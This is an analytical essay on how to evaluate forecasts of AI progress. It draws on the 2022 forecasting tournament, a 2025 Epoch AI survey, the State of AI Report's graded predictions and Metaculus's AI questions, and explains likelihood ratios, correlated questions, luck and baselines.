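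Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers found two conflicting sources for the real figure, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely stated probabilities, which are needed to check their calibration. Kurzweil gave none, so we can't say whether 42% was a good result for him. Comparing his predictions with other people's from 1999 on the same questions would help, but such comparisons are rare.

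Many of the old forecasting projects had no plan to check the results, so their forecasters had little reason to be careful. Even Tetlock's study, which avoided most of these problems, had few forecasts of ten years or more that had come due when he published his book in 2005. For most older forecasts, a judge therefore never reaches the question of whether changed circumstances excuse a miss.

### The 2022 tournament

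In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers required numerical forecasts and planned from the start to check them. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

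| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If a well-calibrated forecaster estimates the chance of a score at least as high as the one that later occurs, these estimates will average about 50% over many questions, because results will land above and below the forecaster's median equally often. Here the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, so both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

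The Olympiad question makes the forecasts look slightly worse than they were. It asked when AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12% and 30%, which are still low. But the three remaining questions all measured language models, so a single underestimate of their progress could explain all three errors.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because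 many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Their forecasts of computing were no better. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with later estimates from Epoch. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. The superforecasters' medians also imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that this is far slower than the historical trend. Many participants had taken the current cost and added a modest amount. Some used chip price data so old that they predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying. Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model moves its median from 2050 to about 2090.

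OpenAI had already finished GPT-4's training run, which exceeded the $35 million forecast, when participants submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022. The investment boom set off by ChatGPT's release a month later therefore doesn't explain the error. The forecasters lacked information about the present, because outsiders didn't know how much OpenAI was spending. That makes their error more forgivable, but it was right to make no allowance for it in the comparison.

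### Contests and surveys about near-term progress

Forecasters had underestimated AI on MATH before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on it in June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt describing such results as in "the far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions.

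Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in mid-2022 also expected some milestones to take years, but these arrived within months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the examples of writing a high-school history essay and answering easily googled questions better than an expert. The survey's condition about disruption to science doesn't excuse these errors, since it covers only negative disruption.

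These examples can't show how accurate the survey was, because people chose them after the milestones had arrived. A fair check would cover the whole list, including milestones that researchers expected by now but that haven't happened. It would also need the probability researchers gave each milestone of arriving by the date being checked, because a median of 2027 still leaves a substantial chance of arrival by 2023.

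Forecasters did better in the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. Its 421 respondents were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. About a third also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
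|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

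On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. On the last two questions, the average was 65%, so people were overconfident about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

The survey gave respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would give $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error and an underestimate of growth explains the rest. Epoch AI attributes even more of the error to underestimated growth, because many respondents who explained their answers seemed to have two- or threefold growth in mind.

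The survey's organisers also annulled one question. Respondents had given the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in each of four areas, but OpenAI then removed one of the areas, persuasion, from its framework. The other three ratings all rose. The median forecasts for those were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Annulment was fairer than reading the persuasion question literally and resolving it No because OpenAI never raised the rating. But with that resolution, the median forecast of 40% would have improved the average to 0.23, which is better than always saying 50%.

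They were less strict about OSWorld, whose developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. They still scored the question, so respondents were judged on a test slightly different from the one they had forecast. Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. A similar survey for 2026 is under way, but it can't be scored until the year ends.

### A report that grades itself

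The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions don't include probabilities, so they can only be scored by hit rate, which depends heavily on how partial hits are counted.

| Rule | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
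|---|---|---|
| Only full hits count | 48% | 20% |
| Two predictions that came true late also count | 51% | 20% |
| Partial hits get half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Partial hits get full credit | 67% | 70% |

Two of the predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2018 the authors predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which happened by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They had graded both predictions as misses, and they kept those grades after the events occurred because they held that a forecast must be capable of being wrong about timing.

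Forgiving lateness in those two cases would hardly change the result. Partial hits matter much more, especially for 2025, when they made up half of the predictions. The authors count a prediction as partial if it had the right trend but the wrong company, or the right event at the wrong size. They acknowledge that this leaves them a lot of discretion, and they publish a reason for every grade so that readers can disagree.

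Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, so a hit rate near 50% doesn't mean the forecasters were guessing. They could easily have raised the rate by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Older predictions were mostly too early, while forecasts of test scores made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too late. Progress did speed up in between, but the two sets also covered different things. Kurzweil was often predicting what ordinary people would buy and use, whereas only one company needs a good enough model to reach a benchmark score. Schools, for example, could have taught most classes online well before 2020, but they didn't want to. People can overestimate how quickly the world will adopt a technology while underestimating how quickly it will improve.

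Later results don't fit this pattern neatly. In the 2025 survey, people got most benchmarks about right, badly underestimated revenue, which depends on adoption, and overestimated public concern about technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the tournament's forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in research papers.

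The State of AI Report says it is better at predicting technology and companies than deals and governments. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. But they scored 67% on policy. Policy and geopolitics together scored 55% on ten predictions, which is too few to show that governments are harder to predict than research.

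Forecasts of inputs haven't reliably been more accurate than forecasts of their consequences. Moravec was right about the speed of supercomputers but wrong about what they would make possible. Kurzweil greatly overestimated how powerful cheap computers would be, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated spending on training. Inputs may be easier to predict than their consequences only when they follow a steady trend. The speed of the best supercomputer had done so for decades, but spending on the largest training run depends on a handful of companies, which can multiply it by ten within a couple of years.

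### Who picks the predictions?

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people who made failed predictions about AI between 1950 and 2025, and all but one expected progress too soon. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the compilers were looking for missed deadlines. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain year can fail only by expecting progress too soon. Sceptics could make the opposite error by saying "AI won't do this before 2060", but they more often say "not for a very long time", which sets no deadline to miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is slanted the other way because it collects cases in which AI surprised experts by improving quickly. Even if every example in both is accurate, either one alone would mislead a reader about how often people are too optimistic.

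Muehlhauser noticed the same habit in arguments about long-range forecasting, where defenders list forecasts that look prescient and critics list embarrassing ones. Fame also affects which predictions get studied. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases in detail, including Kurzweil's book and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Case studies like these can show how someone's reasoning went wrong, but not how often such reasoning goes wrong, because people have forgotten most of the ordinary predictions made at the same time.

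The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey are better evidence because their organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers, though they still had to choose what to ask. About half of the 2025 survey was about benchmarks related to AI research, which its respondents predicted well. The same people would probably have scored worse on a survey with more questions about revenue and public opinion.

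## How much should one hit or miss change our trust in a forecaster?

Most people who forecast AI have made only one or two dated forecasts that anyone remembers. When one of these comes true or fails, we can work out how much it should change our trust by comparing how likely rival forecasters had said that outcome was.

### Credit as a ratio

Suppose forecaster A gave a milestone a 10% chance, forecaster B gave it 50%, and the milestone was reached. B gave this result five times the probability A did. Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply our earlier odds favoring B by this "likelihood ratio" of five. If we started with even odds between the two, they are now five to one for B, which puts 83% of our trust in B's view and 17% in A's.

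If the milestone hadn't arrived, A would have gained much less. A gave that result a 90% chance and B gave it 50%, so the odds would have been 1.8 to one in A's favor.

We should multiply the ratio by how much we already trusted one forecaster over the other. If A's long record had made us trust A ten times as much as B, we should still favour A by two to one after the miss. Against a rival who says 50%, a forecaster who says 99% gains by only about two to one if they are right, but loses by 50 to one if they are wrong.

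The natural logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log scores. B's score is −0.69 and A's is −2.30, a difference of 1.61, which is the logarithm of 5. Adding log scores over independent questions is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

A single question can produce a very large ratio between the probabilities two forecasters gave to the outcome. In early 2025, Metaculus asked whether one of its own forecasting bots would rank in the top 100 of a quarterly contest. Professional forecasters gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. It happened, so the ratio was 116 to one in the bots' favor.

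We shouldn't trust the bots 116 times as much on the next question, because the ratio compares two numbers on one question, and even excellent forecasters sometimes overlook something. If we allow a 5% chance that the professionals had misjudged the question so badly that they might as well have said 50%, their probability was effectively 3.2%, and the ratio falls to about 25. Other evidence favors the professionals. In interim results from a 2024 tournament, Metaculus found eight bots that were significantly worse than the professionals and none that were significantly better.

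### When the outcome is still in doubt

The five-to-one ratio assumes that we know the milestone arrived, but judges make mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolved questions. If 5% of rulings are wrong, A's forecast implies a 14% chance that the judge will say the milestone arrived, and B's still implies 50%, so the ratio falls from 5 to 3.6. The effect is much larger for extreme forecasts. If A had said 0.1%, the ratio would fall from 500 to about 10.

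If the milestone isn't due yet, we can work out our trust in B for each possible outcome and average the two. From even odds, our trust in B would rise to 83% if the milestone arrives and fall to 36% if it doesn't.

| Chance we now give the milestone | Trust in B | Odds, B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 5 to 1 |
| 90% | 79% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 70% | 69% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 30% | 50% | even |

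Someone who trusted A and B equally would have started by giving the milestone a 30% chance, halfway between their forecasts. If they are still at 30%, they have learned nothing about which forecaster is better. Even if they now give it a 50% chance, they should favor B over A by odds of only 1.5 to one.

The chance in the first column has to come from new evidence about AI. If we raised it only because we found B persuasive, we would be using B's opinion as evidence that B is right.

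### Forecasts that fail together

Ten hits may not justify much more trust in a forecaster than one, because all ten may depend on the same thing. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone who, before the 2024 election, answers many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. Someone who mainly wants to top the rankings does better by picking a winner and answering every question as if that win were certain. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer.

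AI forecasts often share one uncertainty, the speed of progress. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of arriving on time if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. An honest forecaster gives each milestone 50%. A gambler assumes fast progress and gives each 90%. If progress turns out to be fast and nine of the ten arrive on time, the gambler gets a better Brier score than the honest forecaster, 0.09 against 0.25.

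The gambler made only one real guess, that progress would be fast, and the honest forecaster gave that a 50% chance, so the correct ratio is two to one in the gambler's favor. If we treated the questions as independent, we would get 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to one.

A simple formula gives the effective number of independent forecasts. If there are n forecasts and each pair of results has correlation r, then:

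effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from averaging errors. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but an error shared by every forecast remains no matter how many we average. In the gambler's example, the correlation is 0.64, so the ten questions count as 10 ÷ 6.76, or about 1.5, independent questions.

| Correlation | 10 forecasts count as | 64 forecasts count as | Most that any number can count as |
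|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 64 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

The 2022 tournament described earlier shows how much correlation between questions can matter. The experts gave each of the four AI results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But AI improved faster than both groups expected, and that one surprise probably explains most of the results. If the correlation was 0.64 here too, the four questions count as about 1.4 independent ones, and the ratio shrinks to about four to one. Both ratios are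 rough, partly because most of the probabilities were for a score at least as high as the actual one, rather than for that exact score.

Nobody can measure such correlations well, since each set of events happens only once. Metaculus therefore proposes rules of thumb. A hundred copies of one question count as a single question, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus admits that reasonable people might choose different weights, and the weights can change the rankings a lot. When Metaculus weighted the questions in its 2024 tournament, one bot rose from 13th to 6th because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th.

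Ignoring correlation can also make a crowd look biased when it was only unlucky. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be only 2.5%. Dillon warned that they probably weren't, since faster or slower progress would affect many of them at once. With a correlation of just 0.1, the chance rises to nearly 20%.

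### What 64 questions about AI showed

People began arguing about Metaculus's record on AI in 2023. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, reported that the community's Brier score was 0.237 in one category of AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as performing "close to randomly".

At the end of May, Metaculus (2023) replied with a review of all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the community forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with better records, scored 0.182.

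A score of 0.207 can seem close to chance or not, depending on how we describe it. A follow-up, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023), put the community's score at 0.210. Grilo noted that someone could get this score by saying 54% for everything that happened and 46% for everything that didn't. Replacing 50% with 54% would seldom change a decision. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says either 71% or 29% gets about the same score and would be quite useful. The second description is more realistic, because nobody is on the right side of 50% every time.

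Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd by letting each of the 64 questions resolve Yes with the probability the real crowd had given it. This crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance alone. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so it probably understates the role of luck.

A crowd that always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still do no better than chance. Metaculus was therefore wrong to argue that nobody could conclude the crowd was near chance because the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration.

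Grilo's follow-up is better evidence that the crowd had some skill. Grilo tested a rule that predicts each question from how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved Yes. On AI questions, the rule scored 0.248, clearly worse than the community, while the weighted forecast scored 0.160 by Grilo's count. The crowd also did well on 88 questions with numerical answers. Its average error score on those was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible range.

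The more correlated the questions were, the less this evidence should raise our trust in the crowd. Suppose the crowd had always said 71% or 29% and been right 71% of the time. Over 64 independent questions, that record would favour the crowd over someone who always said 50% by about 340 to one. If the questions were so correlated that they counted as only six independent ones, it would favour the crowd by less than two to one. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since the questions covered laws, funding and export bans as well as what AI could do.

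A similar dispute began when Prieto reviewed an AI tournament and wrote that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on numerical questions. About 70% of its forecasts had done better than one that spread probability evenly over the possible answers. A Metaculus researcher replied that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time.

Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a newer score for AI questions alone. The 64 questions had all resolved within about six months of ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how well the crowd forecasts AI now. The 2025 survey described earlier is more recent but surveyed different forecasters.

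Even a test of 64 independent questions would often fail to show which of two forecasters is better. In a simulation from Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

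### Right for the wrong reason

People usually hear about a forecaster because of a hit, which makes luck a bigger problem. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the top few never won. Those top few gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker forecasters happened to err toward what actually occurred.

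The effect was weaker when even the best forecasters made large errors. The model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, which Aldous considers unrealistic. Real superforecasters have stayed accurate from year to year. But someone who becomes famous for predicting one AI breakthrough is like the winner of a much shorter tournament, possibly with thousands of entrants.

We can look for luck by examining the forecaster's reasons. The bots that gave 81% were generally optimistic about AI, and they were right partly because they had failed to find their current rankings. The professionals knew that two of the bots were ranked 277th and 299th at the time, but relied on this too heavily.

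A persuasive explanation is easier to produce than an accurate forecast, which is one reason to judge forecasters by outcomes alone. Judges also tend to prefer reasons they already agree with, and some good forecasters explain themselves badly. Knowing how something works doesn't guarantee good predictions about it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, in Jacob Steinhardt's contests on AI benchmarks, experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. The bots' optimism about AI was a crude reason, but a forecaster who relied on it would have done well on many benchmark questions since 2021.

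The case for judging a forecaster's reasons is that long-range forecasts produce very few outcomes. If a forecaster's only major prediction takes ten years to resolve, the result may give us a single likelihood ratio of five to one. If the forecaster also explains how the outcome will come about, we have more to check and can check it sooner. We also want to know whether the same thinking will work next time, and we can't learn that from a lucky guess.

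Evaluators can combine the two approaches if forecasters give probabilities for the steps as well as the outcome. Suppose forecaster C expects a milestone by 2030 because developers will carry out much larger training runs. C gives the larger runs a 90% chance, and the milestone a 60% chance with them and 5% without. Forecaster D gives the larger runs a 50% chance and the milestone a 30% chance either way. The milestone then arrives without the larger runs.

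| What we count | C's probability | D's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives | 54.5% | 30% | 1.8 to 1 for C |
| The milestone arrives without larger runs | 0.5% | 15% | 30 to 1 for D |

C made the better forecast of the milestone and should get credit for it. But we should trust D's view of AI much more from now on, because C had almost ruled out what happened.

This works only because C gave numbers in advance. If C had just mentioned larger training runs, C could later say they were only an example, while a critic could say the whole argument depended on them. It is hard to settle whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about Biological Anchors for the right reason, partly because he gave so few numbers. When a forecaster gives reasons without probabilities, it is safer to score only the outcome and use the reasons only to decide which later forecasts to watch.

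### Choosing a baseline

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. We can only tell how good forecasters are by comparing them with others, and the likelihood ratio includes this comparison. If a simple rule gave an event a 90% chance and the forecaster gave it 95%, the ratio is only 1.06 if the event happens.

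An average Brier score doesn't correct for easy questions in this way. Someone who always gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time will score about 0.05, far better than Metaculus's 0.207 on AI questions, without knowing anything about any particular event. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd's forecast. The forecaster can then look at the crowd's forecast, because copying it would show no improvement.

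For many AI questions, the obvious baseline is the current trend, extended forward. Dillon checked 16 numerical questions, and only two answers fell within the middle half of the range that forecasters expected. Both were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which Dillon thought people could mostly predict by extrapolating, so those hits deserve little credit. A forecaster who correctly predicts a break in a trend deserves much more, because the trend made that result look unlikely. To calculate the credit, someone has to choose the trend beforehand and say how far the result might stray from it.

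A new benchmark has no past scores to extrapolate from, so the best baseline for judging a forecast about it is another forecaster's prediction from the same date. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems, and within months OpenAI's o3 reached 25%.

The date of a forecast matters because later forecasters have more evidence. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI or transformative AI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If it does arrive by then, the result will favor someone who said 50% that month over Samotsvety by a factor of 1.8. It would seem to favor the same forecast over the 8% from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model by a factor of more than six, but most of that difference would come from what everyone learned between 2020 and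 2023.
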